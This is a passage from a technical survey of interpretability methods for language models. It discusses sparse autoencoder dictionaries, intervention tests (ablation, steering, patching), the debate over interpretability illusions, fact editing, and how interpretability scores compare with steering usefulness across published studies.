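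$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for a small $\delta$, together with enough variety in which latents occur together. The eight-latent dictionary fails badly. The code with red = 1, cube = 1 and red cube = −√2 has a squared length of 4, but its decoder vectors cancel to zero. Nelson and colleagues built SAEs with better stability and lower error than the TopK versions they compared them with. They describe agreement between runs as a prerequisite for recovering the true features, since two conflicting answers can't both be right.

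### Checking against known features

With artificial data, researchers know the true features and can check whether an SAE that reconstructs the data well has found them. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, while the TopK design recovered 43 per cent.

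The failure occurred even though the data contained enough information to recover the features. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while another design, BatchTopK, explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. The artificial features occurred independently, unlike concepts in real text, so these percentages don't apply to language models.

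Korznikov and colleagues also measured how well their partly random SAEs rebuild a language model's activations. A fully trained SAE explained 85 per cent of the variance, compared with 58 per cent for an SAE with random, fixed decoder vectors and 60 per cent for one with random, fixed encoder vectors. An SAE whose decoder vectors were held near their random starting points, at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, explained 79 per cent. It also scored close to the fully trained SAE at identifying a concept such as sentiment with a single latent (0.69 against 0.72) and in a test of editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

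The near-match is less damaging than it sounds, because 0.8 is a loose constraint. A vector of length 1 that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, which leaves plenty of room to learn in a space of thousands of dimensions. The fully fixed versions are a cleaner comparison, and they reconstruct clearly worse. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict on SAEs.

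Board games offer a middle case because the correct internal state of the trained network is partly known. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes how Karvonen and colleagues took a transformer trained on chess moves and rebuilt the board from latents that reliably indicated particular board properties. The best dictionaries scored 0.85, compared with 0.01 for dictionaries from an untrained network, so the latents captured something the network had learned. When each property had to match a single latent, the best score was only 0.48. Linear probes scored 0.98 on both measures. Much of what the network represented was therefore spread over several latents or missing from the dictionary.

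### The part that no latent explains

Every dictionary leaves a remainder, $h - \hat{h}$. In Leask and colleagues' experiments, increasing the number of latents from 768 to 98,304 reduced the squared error from 2.72 to 1.14, but the last doubling reduced it only from 1.21 to 1.14. Some of the remainder consists of concepts the dictionary lacks, as the "make sure" latent shows, and some may have a structure that no sparse sum of directions captures.

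The reconstruction error can matter to the network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reviews work by Marks and colleagues, who explained a small model's handling of subject–verb agreement with about 100 latents and kept the error as an extra component. Removing the error in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Some newer methods reproduce a network's output exactly on a given prompt, but only because they add the error back in. So if a dictionary has no latent for deception, that is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent deception.

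### Products of the instrument or parts of the network

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a list of the features the network uses. On this view, latents are largely products of the SAE. The evidence is that they change with the SAE's size, design and starting weights. Alternatively, a dictionary may mix accidents of training with a stable core that belongs to the network. Gerasimov and colleagues provide the best support for this second view. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share of latents collapsed, so stability depends on something the network learned. Description scores could still stay high, as Heap and colleagues had also found.

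Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, also connect stability with meaning, but they use "stability" for something else, namely how easily the latents of one dictionary can be told apart. If at most $K$ latents are active at once and $\mu$ is the greatest overlap between any two decoder vectors (after a rescaling of the space), each activation has only one such code when

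$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K-1}$$

With 50 active latents, no overlap may exceed about 0.01. Real dictionaries rarely meet this limit fully, so the stability score measures how close they come. Across 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE design, the score had a rank correlation of 0.71 with ratings of the extent to which latents had a single meaning. Each of the 40 points is an average over several layers or processing steps. The result shows that some kinds of SAE do better on both measures. It does not show that a more stable latent is more likely to have one meaning, or that it would reappear in another run.

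A perfect stability score does not identify the network's own units either. If latents in the cube example can take negative values, as they can in Hu and colleagues' preferred design, one dictionary can have a colour latent and a shape latent, and another can have two diagonal latents. Both pairs are at right angles, so both dictionaries get perfect scores for stability and reconstruction. Hu and colleagues' individual latents also seldom matched human concepts. A single latent was enough for only about 1 per cent of the basic units of meaning in HowNet, an expert-made dictionary of concepts, and most of these units needed more than six latents.

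Testing whether latents reappear across runs has a similar limit. On the cubes and eggs, the sparsity penalty would favour the object latents in every run, so they could be stable without being the variables the network uses. Philosophers of measurement expect any instrument to be repeatable, but repeatability rules out accidents of the starting weights, not a bias that every run shares. The evidence so far suggests that stable latents and recurring subspaces reflect structure in the network, while the way an SAE divides that structure into single latents depends partly on the SAE. An intervention could distinguish between the two dictionaries in the cube example, because changing the colour coordinate alone would change the network's answer about colour but not its answer about shape.

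## Features as points of control over behaviour

The result of changing a unit depends on what later layers do with it, so intervening seems to be the most direct way to find out what a network computes with. Researchers can change a unit in three ways, which can give different answers. A network can also respond strongly to a change in something it never normally uses, and barely respond when something it does use is removed.

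### Ablation, steering and patching

Ablation tests whether a unit is necessary for a behaviour, and steering tests whether changing the unit is sufficient to produce it. Patching tests whether the unit carries the difference between two inputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains patching with two prompts. Researchers run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store one of its activations. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replace the corresponding activation with the stored one. If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that activation carries information that distinguishes the prompts.

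Researchers can also patch along a single direction $v$, leaving everything at right angles to it unchanged. If $h_A$ is the activation for the Eiffel Tower and $h_B$ the one for the Colosseum, the patched activation is

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

A tiny network from the same paper shows how the three interventions can disagree. It takes a number $x$, computes three units with the values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. For an input of 1, the output is normally 1. The table shows what it becomes after each intervention:

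| Unit | Normal value | Set the unit to 0 | Add 1 to the unit | Patch in its value from input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | $x$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| $h_3$ | $x$ | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The unit $h_1$ follows the input exactly, so it would pass a description test, but it has no effect on the output. The unit $h_2$ responds only to steering. Only $h_3$ passes all three forms of the control test.

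Whether a unit is necessary or sufficient also depends on the units around it. Suppose two units each have the value 1. If the output is the larger of the two, raising one of them to 5 changes the output to 5, but setting one to 0 changes nothing. If the output is the smaller of the two, setting one to 0 changes the output to 0, but raising one changes nothing.

### Control through an unused pathway

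In the tiny network, $h_2$ is zero for every input, so steering with it shows what the network would do in a state it never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural distribution. This can be harmless, as when setting $h_1$ to 1,000 creates a very unusual activation but leaves the output the same. Setting $h_2$ to 1 is a smaller change, but it makes an unused unit look important.

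Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can mislead too, even though the new value comes from a real input. In the tiny network, the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ combines $h_1$, which has no effect on the output, with $h_2$, which is always zero. Patching along $v$ from input 5 into input 1 gives the activation $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output 5, the same output as patching $h_3$. The difference between the inputs along $v$ comes from $h_1$, but the patch transfers half of it into $h_2$, which changes the output. This direction also passes the other two forms of the test. Removing the activation's component along $v$ reduces the output to 0, and increasing that component increases the output.

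Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in OpenAI's language model GPT-2 Small. They studied unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to someone. The model has to supply the missing name, which is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Earlier work had found that certain attention heads pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributed little. Makelov and colleagues looked for this position signal in that MLP and in the residual stream after it. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in a chosen way.

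They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Inside the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

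The disconnected part is the part that can't affect later computations. An MLP in GPT-2 Small reduces 3,072 values to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its inner activation have no effect on anything later. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues treated the part that three important attention heads don't read as disconnected. All three patches work in the residual stream, but in the MLP, most of the effect disappears without the disconnected part, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They called the MLP effect an interpretability illusion.

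### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected that name and argued that removing the disconnected part can make good directions look bad. In the tiny network, even the direction of $h_3$ has a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, which adds nothing to the output because $2 \times (-0.4) + 0.8 = 0$. When they patched from 5 into 1 using only the remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, the output was 1.8 instead of 5.

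That figure depends on using the remainder at its reduced length. With the remainder's length restored to 1, patching along it gives the full 5, but so does patching along the connected part of the supposedly illusory direction. At the reduced lengths, the illusory direction gives an output of 2.6, which is better than $h_3$. The check therefore can't identify the illusory direction in this network under either convention. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden units swaps the two directions' roles. They argue that the distinction is more meaningful in a real transformer, where attention heads and MLPs have different functions.

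Wu and colleagues also questioned the experiments. Patching along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, compared with 74.8 per cent for the residual stream direction, and they regarded the lower figure as a failure to find anything. They pointed out that the preference measure can fall by half when the probability of the right name drops only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, so a large shift from one of them matters even if the answer stays the same.

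Both groups found the signal in the residual stream after layer 8, and neither thinks the model normally stores it in the MLP. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version of the paper by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). The practical advice from Makelov, Lange and colleagues doesn't depend on the word "illusion". They recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, which all updates at a position pass through, and confirming each direction's role with other experiments.

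### Where a fact is and where researchers can edit it

The same problem arises when researchers change a model's weights. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption that the best place to edit a fact is the place that stores it. They compared two measurements at each layer of the language model GPT-J, using 652 facts that the model completed correctly.

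To locate a fact, they added noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "Paris", so that the right answer became unlikely. They then restored the original activations around one layer and measured how much of the lost probability returned. To edit the fact, they used ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new, false answer.

The two measurements were almost unrelated. At layer 6, the usual layer for editing, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the location of the fact raised this to 94.8 per cent. ROME succeeded almost everywhere, which left little variation for location to explain. But location added at most 3.2 percentage points even with weaker editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact.

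Hase and colleagues suggested that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers supply. Makelov and colleagues proposed, more specifically, that an edit activates a normally inactive pathway. They found that changes along single directions in the MLP closely approximated ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. The changes had almost no effect without the disconnected parts of those directions.

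Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, later tested the inference on truthfulness. They started with an existing method that uses probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, then adds a fixed direction to each chosen head's output. This made the model's answers more truthful, and editing random sets of 16 heads worked much less well, which by itself suggests that the chosen heads are special.

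Wang and Veitch then trained the edits themselves to favour truthful answers over false ones. Random sets of heads now often did as well as the chosen heads, and about as well as fine-tuning across all the model's attention layers. Five of 24 single heads picked at random were just as effective, and none of the five had a high probe score.

These edits change the network locally, but their strength at each token depends on the output of every head in the layer, so an edit to one head can use information from the others. The experiment therefore shows that edits in many places can control truthfulness, but not that information about truthfulness is equally available in all of those places.

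### Units that a network uses but doesn't seem to need

A network may also use a unit whose removal changes nothing. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and others, which found that later components of a language model can compensate when researchers ablate an earlier one. These backup components are normally inactive.

Ablating a unit can hide its role if a later unit compensates for the loss. Suppose unit $a$ copies a signal $s$, a later unit computes $b = \max(0, s - a)$, and the output is $a + b$. When $s = 1$, unit $a$ is 1 and unit $b$ is 0, so $a$ supplies the whole output. If researchers ablate $a$ by setting it to 0, $b$ rises to 1 and the output stays the same. To see what $a$ contributes, they have to ablate it while holding $b$ at its normal value of 0, which makes the output fall to 0.

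Redundancy has a similar effect without any component changing its behaviour. If two units carry the same information and either is enough to produce the output, ablating one leaves the output unchanged. If removing a rain latent leaves "umbrella" just as likely, other units may carry the same information.

Controlling a feature may also require changing many units together. In GPT-2 Small, Wu and colleagues tried to change the position signal by patching along directions in single attention heads in layer 8. For every head, the share of answers that changed as predicted was close to zero. The share was still below 20 per cent when they patched the two most important heads together, but about 48 per cent when they patched the output of the whole attention block. Testing only single heads would have missed the signal, although the layer carries it.

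Researchers can reduce this problem by testing groups of units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied three SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, looking for latents active on at least 90 per cent of the examples in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to certain words, and the model has to give the right label when those words reappear. Ablating nine latents of a TopK SAE reduced accuracy on this task from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while ablating nine other latents with similar activity left it at 93.6 per cent on average. The nine latents clearly matter as a group, but the result doesn't show that each is necessary.

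### Whether a latent has the same effect in different contexts

Hoang and colleagues also measured whether ablating the same latent changes the output in the same way each time. For each context $c$ in which latent $j$ is active, they rebuilt the activation with and without that latent, ran the rest of the model on both versions, and compared the logits, the scores a model gives each possible next token:

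$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \text{logits without latent } j - \text{logits with latent } j$$

Both runs use a rebuilt activation, which keeps the SAE's reconstruction error out of the comparison. Removing the latent always subtracts a multiple of the same decoder vector from the layer's activation, but later layers can turn that change into different effects in different contexts. If the effects all point in nearly the same direction, steering with the latent should have a predictable result.

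Hoang and colleagues had enough data to examine 10,632 latents that an automatic search had linked to the countries of cities, and only 25 had effects along one shared direction. Between 14 and 36 per cent, depending on the SAE, had effects that varied in a simpler way than the rest, usually across several directions. Of 239 latents selected for tasks that depend on the prompt, such as copying, only three had effects along one direction, and most fitted none of the patterns well enough to receive a label.

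A latent can pass the control test even if its effect changes between prompts. If a latent helps the model copy a word, ablating it should make "apple" less likely in one prompt and "car" less likely in another. The label "copying" predicts both changes to the logits. The results are more troubling for country latents, because a label such as "France" suggests a more constant effect. However, the results come from one layer of one model, with at most 64 contexts for each latent.

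### Steering along a curve

Ordinary steering moves an activation in a straight line, which may be the wrong path. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?". They averaged the activations for each answer and found that the seven averages formed a loop, with the days of the week in order.

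If the days lay evenly on a circle, the midpoint of a straight line from Tuesday to Friday would be only 22 per cent of the radius from the centre. Activations for real days would all be much further out. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore fitted a smooth curve $s(u)$ through the averages, where $u$ is the position along the curve, and compared two paths between a starting activation $h_0$ and a final one $h_1$:

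$$\text{straight: } (1-t)h_0 + t h_1 \qquad \text{curved: } s\big((1-t)u_0 + t u_1\big)$$

Both paths have the same start and end points as $t$ rises from 0 to 1. On the curved path, called manifold steering, the model's answer moved through the days in order. On the straight path, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes an unrelated token became more likely than any day. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the outputs deviated from those the model gives without intervention. Across tasks on weekdays, months, letters and ages, the total deviation was 2.8 times lower on average for the curved path than for the straight path.

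Wurgaft and colleagues then worked in reverse, choosing a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the activations they found followed the curve more closely than the straight path did, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 compared with 0.42 (1 is a perfect fit). This is stronger evidence that the curve matters to the model's behaviour, because the search began with outputs. But the search covered only the 32 directions in which the activations varied most.

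Steering can therefore fail because researchers chose the wrong path, even when the network uses the representation. The method has so far worked for concepts whose order researchers already know. Wurgaft and colleagues haven't tested it on refusal or flattery, where nobody knows what shape to look for.

### What to report from a control test

A control test should report how strongly the researchers changed the unit. It should give results at several strengths and compare those strengths with the unit's values on ordinary text. When researchers set the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest normal value, Claude described itself as the bridge. This shows that the latent can control the model's output, but not how much it contributes at normal strength.

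A test of whether a feature controls behaviour should also report side effects. A steered model could avoid false answers by giving useless ones, so Wang and Veitch multiply its truthfulness score by its informativeness score. Hase and colleagues check whether an edit still works when they reword the prompt, and whether it wrongly changes facts about similar subjects. For example, if an edit makes the model place Paris in another country, the model should still place Marseille in France.

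The comparison with random directions or units has to be fair. Hoang and colleagues chose control latents that were active about as often and as strongly as the ones they were testing, and repeated the comparison 20 times. This matters when effects are small. Ablating five latents of a ReLU SAE reduced accuracy on a copying task to 95.7 per cent, while ablating random latents reduced it to 98.3 per cent. If researchers train an intervention, they should train the random comparison in the same way. When Wang and Veitch did this, their chosen heads no longer stood out from random ones.

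Finally, the test should cover contexts other than those used to choose the unit. Makelov and colleagues tested their position directions on new names, objects and sentence templates. For factual recall, however, they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues objected that such a direction might only produce the one answer it was trained to produce.

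## How far the three tests disagree in measured cases

The correlation between two tests' scores across many latents doesn't show whether the tests agree about a particular latent. Suppose a hundred latents have description scores between 0.90 and 0.95, and all of them steer the model as their labels predict. If the small differences in description score are unrelated to the small differences in steering, the correlation is zero, although every latent passes both tests. Now suppose the two scores rise together across ninety-nine latents, but the hundredth has an excellent description and no effect on the output. The correlation is high, but an engineer who tries to steer the model with the hundredth latent will fail.

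### Scoring a latent's inputs and outputs

Arad and colleagues scored both sides of 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma 2, for a total of 2,600 latents in the 2-billion-parameter model and 4,200 in the 9-billion-parameter model. They first used the logit lens to list 20 tokens for each latent. The logit lens multiplies a vector, here the latent's decoder vector, by the model's final output matrix to see which tokens the vector promotes.

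The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are on the list. For the output score, they ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with the latent strongly amplified, and found the listed token that the model now ranked highest. If that token has rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and probability $p$, its value is

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right) p$$

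The output score is the increase in this value over a normal run. With 100,000 tokens and a rank of 100, the factor in brackets is 0.999, so for any token near the top, the score nearly equals the token's gain in probability.

Latents in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern was reversed in the last third of the layers, and both scores were low in the layers between. For example, the "primary" latent from layer 8 has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, while the "hair" latent from layer 22 has scores of 0 and 0.81. A few latents score well on both. One from layer 18 has "contact" at the top of its list and activates on that word, but steering with it makes the model write "lenses", which is further down the list.

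This opposition comes partly from how the scores are defined, since both use the same list of tokens. A latent that helps to predict the next word will usually activate on the word before it, which is unlikely to be on the list. The hair latent's input score of 0 therefore doesn't mean that it failed a description test. Late layers also have less computation between the latent and the output, so a latent there can more easily promote its listed tokens.

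The scores do show that the tokens that activate a latent are a poor guide to steering with it. When Arad and colleagues kept only latents with output scores of at least 0.9, the average number of listed tokens in a short steered text rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. They also tried selection on AxBench, a public benchmark that rates steered answers from 0 to 2:

| Steering Gemma 2 9B with SAE latents | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
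|---|---|---|
| AxBench's published result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues' rerun, no selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The reported two- to threefold improvement is relative to the published results. Compared with the paper's own rerun, selection improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Prompting alone scored about 1.07 in the published results.

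### One latent, two descriptions

A fairer comparison lets each side have its own description. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced an intervention score for this purpose. A language model describes what steering with a latent does, and the score measures how much more probable that description $z$ becomes to a judge who has read the steered text:

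$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

A score of 3 means the description became about 20 times as probable. Very strong steering can force a recognisable output from almost any latent, so the comparison has to use a fixed steering strength, measured by how far steering shifts the model's next-token probabilities.

Across latents, the intervention score had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing score, which tests a description of the inputs. One latent from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B has no simple description in terms of its inputs, with a detection score of only 0.6, but amplifying it makes the model write words about reputation. A high intervention score shows that a latent's effect is easy to describe, but not that the effect matches the label researchers wrote from the inputs.

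Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, proposed a measure that does use the same label on both sides. They steer with a unit at several strengths and have a judge decide how often the output contains the labelled concept. If $R_0$ is the share with the unit set to zero and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any strength, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\, 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

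If the concept appears in 10 per cent of outputs with the unit at zero and in 55 per cent at the best strength, the score is 0.5. Taking the best of several strengths inflates the score, because chance alone will make one of them look better than the rest.

Puri and colleagues also split the description test into three measures, which disagree with one another. Clarity measures whether new text written from the label activates the unit. Responsiveness measures whether the unit activates more strongly on natural text that expresses the concept, and purity measures whether its strongest activations are exclusive to the concept. For example, one latent responds to the phrase "under someone's belt" but is labeled "belt". The label scores well on natural text, where the strongly activating passages do contain the word, but poorly on new text about belts. In a sample of 1,000 neurons from Llama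 3.1 8B, the 10% with the best scores for predicted activations had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and worse purity.

The two sides agree more closely in a case where researchers could edit the input directly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) applies an SAE to the part of a driving system that plans the car's path. The researchers turned a green traffic light red in the camera image, or added a stop sign or a pedestrian, and measured how each latent's activation changed. They then amplified the same latents without editing the image and measured the change in braking. For all three edits, latents that responded more to the edit also tended to increase braking more. However, the comparison covers only the latents that responded most, so it would miss any that control braking without responding to the edits.

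### Do better-described dictionaries steer better?

Researchers often choose between whole SAEs, so they need to know whether the SAE with better descriptions is also better for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compares 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. The interpretability of each SAE is its average description score over 1,000 latents. For steering, the experimenters drew 100 of those latents, and a judge gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. They combined the ratings by the harmonic mean, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a 0 on any of the three gives 0.

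The study measures agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs of SAEs that the two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. $\tau$ was 0.298 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). If there were no ties, the SAE with the better descriptions was also better at steering in about 65 per cent of pairs. Agreement was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54. Among SAEs with about 520 active latents it was −0.22, but that group had only 15 SAEs, so the figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

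Even a perfect correlation between dictionaries' average scores on the description and control tests would not show that the same latents pass both. Suppose that in one dictionary 40 per cent of latents pass only the description test, another 40 per cent pass only the control test, and the rest pass neither. In a second dictionary, both shares are 50 per cent. The second dictionary has the higher average on both tests, but neither dictionary contains a latent that passes both.

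The experimenters then looked for latents that steer well. They amplified each latent and measured the change in the model's confidence, using the average log probability of its $k$ most likely next tokens:

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

Selecting latents with large changes in either direction raised the steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 in Qwen 2.5 3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 in Gemma 2 9B. In all three models, this worked better than selecting by Arad and colleagues' output score. The rule ignores labels, so it finds latents that affect the output in any way.

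After selection, the correlation with interpretability fell to −0.07, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.07. The paper concludes that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the most useful latents. But this second correlation uses the percentage gain from selection, not the steering score. Suppose selection raises a well-described SAE from 0.20 to 0.40 and a badly described one from 0.10 to 0.20. Both gain 100 per cent, so the gain is unrelated to the descriptions, yet the well-described SAE still steers twice as well. The interpretability score is also still averaged over the whole SAE. Testing the conclusion would require description scores for the selected latents.

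### When the true features are known

In a language model, a latent may fail a control test because it matches no real feature or because the test is faulty. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) avoided this ambiguity with a small artificial network like that of Elhage and colleagues. The network had to fit 32 features into 8 dimensions and kept 22 of the features. Bal trained two TopK SAEs on its activations, a good one with 4 active latents and a deliberately poor one with 13.

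A feature counted as recovered if its absolute cosine similarity with some decoder vector was at least 0.9. Bal then presented each feature alone, checked whether the matching latent activated, and tried ablating the latent and steering with it. A latent that never activated was "causally inert", because ablating an activation that is already zero changes nothing.

The good SAE recovered all 22 features, but 2 of the matching latents were inert despite similarities above 0.999. The poor SAE recovered 18 features, and 3 of the matching latents were inert. Bal's headline figure of 77 per cent inert is much higher and comes from an earlier run of the poor SAE. In that run, 17 of the best matches for the 22 features were inert, but only one of the 17 met the 0.9 threshold for recovery.

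All five inert matches in the later run arose because the network had stored features in pairs that point in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one latent for each pair. Suppose feature A is +1 on some axis, feature B is −1, and the latent's value is $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$. When B is present, $h = -1$ and the latent is 0, so ablating it has no effect. But setting the latent to −1 rebuilds B exactly. In the good SAE, setting one such latent to a negative value changed the output for its inert feature 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average.

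It is debatable whether B was ever recovered. This SAE's encoder can't produce negative values, so the latent never represents B in normal use. If Bal had kept the sign when matching, B would have counted as missing from the dictionary. The inert matches are therefore partly a product of the matching rule, but they also show that comparing decoder vectors doesn't test whether the encoder ever activates the latent.

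Bal's first steering code had a related error: it always increased the latent, regardless of the sign of the match. When a latent pointed the opposite way from its feature, increasing it pushed the feature's output below zero. The network's final ReLU then set that output to zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0. Bal caught the error with a test case whose right answer was known. A control test may therefore show no effect only because the researchers pushed the latent the wrong way. Puri and colleagues avoid assuming a direction by multiplying neuron activations by both negative and positive factors.

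Among latents that did activate, closer matches generally had more specific effects when ablated. The correlation between similarity and log specificity was 0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the poor one, though each figure comes from about 20 latents. Bal also tried the method with 83 concepts on a public SAE for GPT-2 Small. Only 7 passed a lower threshold of 0.5, too few to estimate how often matches are inert, though one of them was.

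### What makes a latent easy to steer with

Latents that do steer a model differ in how much force they need. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, asked whether the SAE's weights predict this before anyone runs the model. They defined the cost of a latent as the smallest strength that raises the model's rate of refusing requests by 10 percentage points:

$$\alpha^* = \min\{\alpha : B(\alpha) - B(0) \ge 0.10\}$$

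Here $B(\alpha)$ is the refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts at strength $\alpha$. The main predictor was neighbour density, the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder vector and its 50 nearest neighbours in the dictionary.

Latents in denser neighbourhoods tended to need less steering strength. The rank correlation between density and the strength needed was −0.55 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, between −0.29 and −0.51 in two layers of Gemma 2 2B, and about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3 8B it was close to zero among latents that could steer at all. Density helps to rank latents but hardly predicts the strength each one needs, since a regression on all the predictors explained almost none of the variation in new data.

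Khan and colleagues attribute the pattern to overlap between decoder vectors. If two vectors have a cosine similarity of $c$, adding $\alpha$ times one of them also moves the activation by $\alpha c$ along the other. Steering a latent therefore promotes refusal more strongly when its neighbours also promote refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered latents were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of other latents. A control test may therefore succeed because of a group of similar latents, even when researchers changed only one.

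*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* provides some evidence that the latents whose activations best distinguish a property are not always the best for steering. The paper ranked latents by how differently they activate on texts with and without a property, which is a common way to choose them for steering. It then kept the top 50 and replaced the next 50 with random picks from a wider range of ranks. Some of the 32 random sets steered better than the original top 100, although a few would probably do so by chance. Adding latents with decoder vectors similar to those of the highest-ranked ones gave more systematic gains, but the size of the gains varied. In making text less toxic, one method's success rate rose from 80.8 to 85.3 per cent on Llama 2 7B, but only from 73.77 to 73.79 per cent on Gemma 2 2B.

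Inputs and effects also disagree in the refusal results. Of the 75 latents chosen from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, 59 never activated on 99 safety-related reference prompts, yet steering with 73 of the 75 raised the refusal rate by at least 10 points at some strength. Khan and colleagues didn't steer with random directions for comparison, so it is unclear how much of this effect is specific to the latents they chose.

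### Reconstruction and practical usefulness

*SAEBench* offers the broadest comparison of reconstruction with other goals. Its developers trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. The clearest mismatch concerns Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow latents together by training nested dictionaries of increasing size. At the usual levels of sparsity, they reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but did best on five other measures:

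- Absorption, which checks for latents that stay off when they should be active.
- Sparse probing, which checks whether a few latents can identify a concept.
- RAVEL, which checks whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still associates Paris with French.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR), which checks whether ablating latents for one concept, such as gender, removes its influence on a classifier for another, such as profession.
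- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which checks whether ablating latents for one class damages the probe for that class and spares the others.

In this list, only RAVEL is a control test in the sense used here. SCR and TPP ablate latents but measure the effect on a probe, without running the rest of the model.

Larger dictionaries generally had better reconstruction and description scores, but in most designs they did worse on absorption and SCR. The developers suspect feature splitting is the cause.

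Some of these disagreements may come from faulty scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the benchmark's measures and tested three of them (sparse probing, SCR and TPP) on SAEs trained on artificial activations with known features. SCR gave a perfect dictionary a lower score than 11 of 35 trained ones. On a real language model, when the test ablated many latents, TPP scores fell during training, as if training made the SAE worse. Chanin recommends against using SCR or TPP. Matryoshka SAEs still lead on absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL, so the mismatch with reconstruction does not depend on those two scores.

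Noise also weakens correlations between scores that are sound on average. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the shares of variation in two scores that aren't noise, the correlation researchers observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

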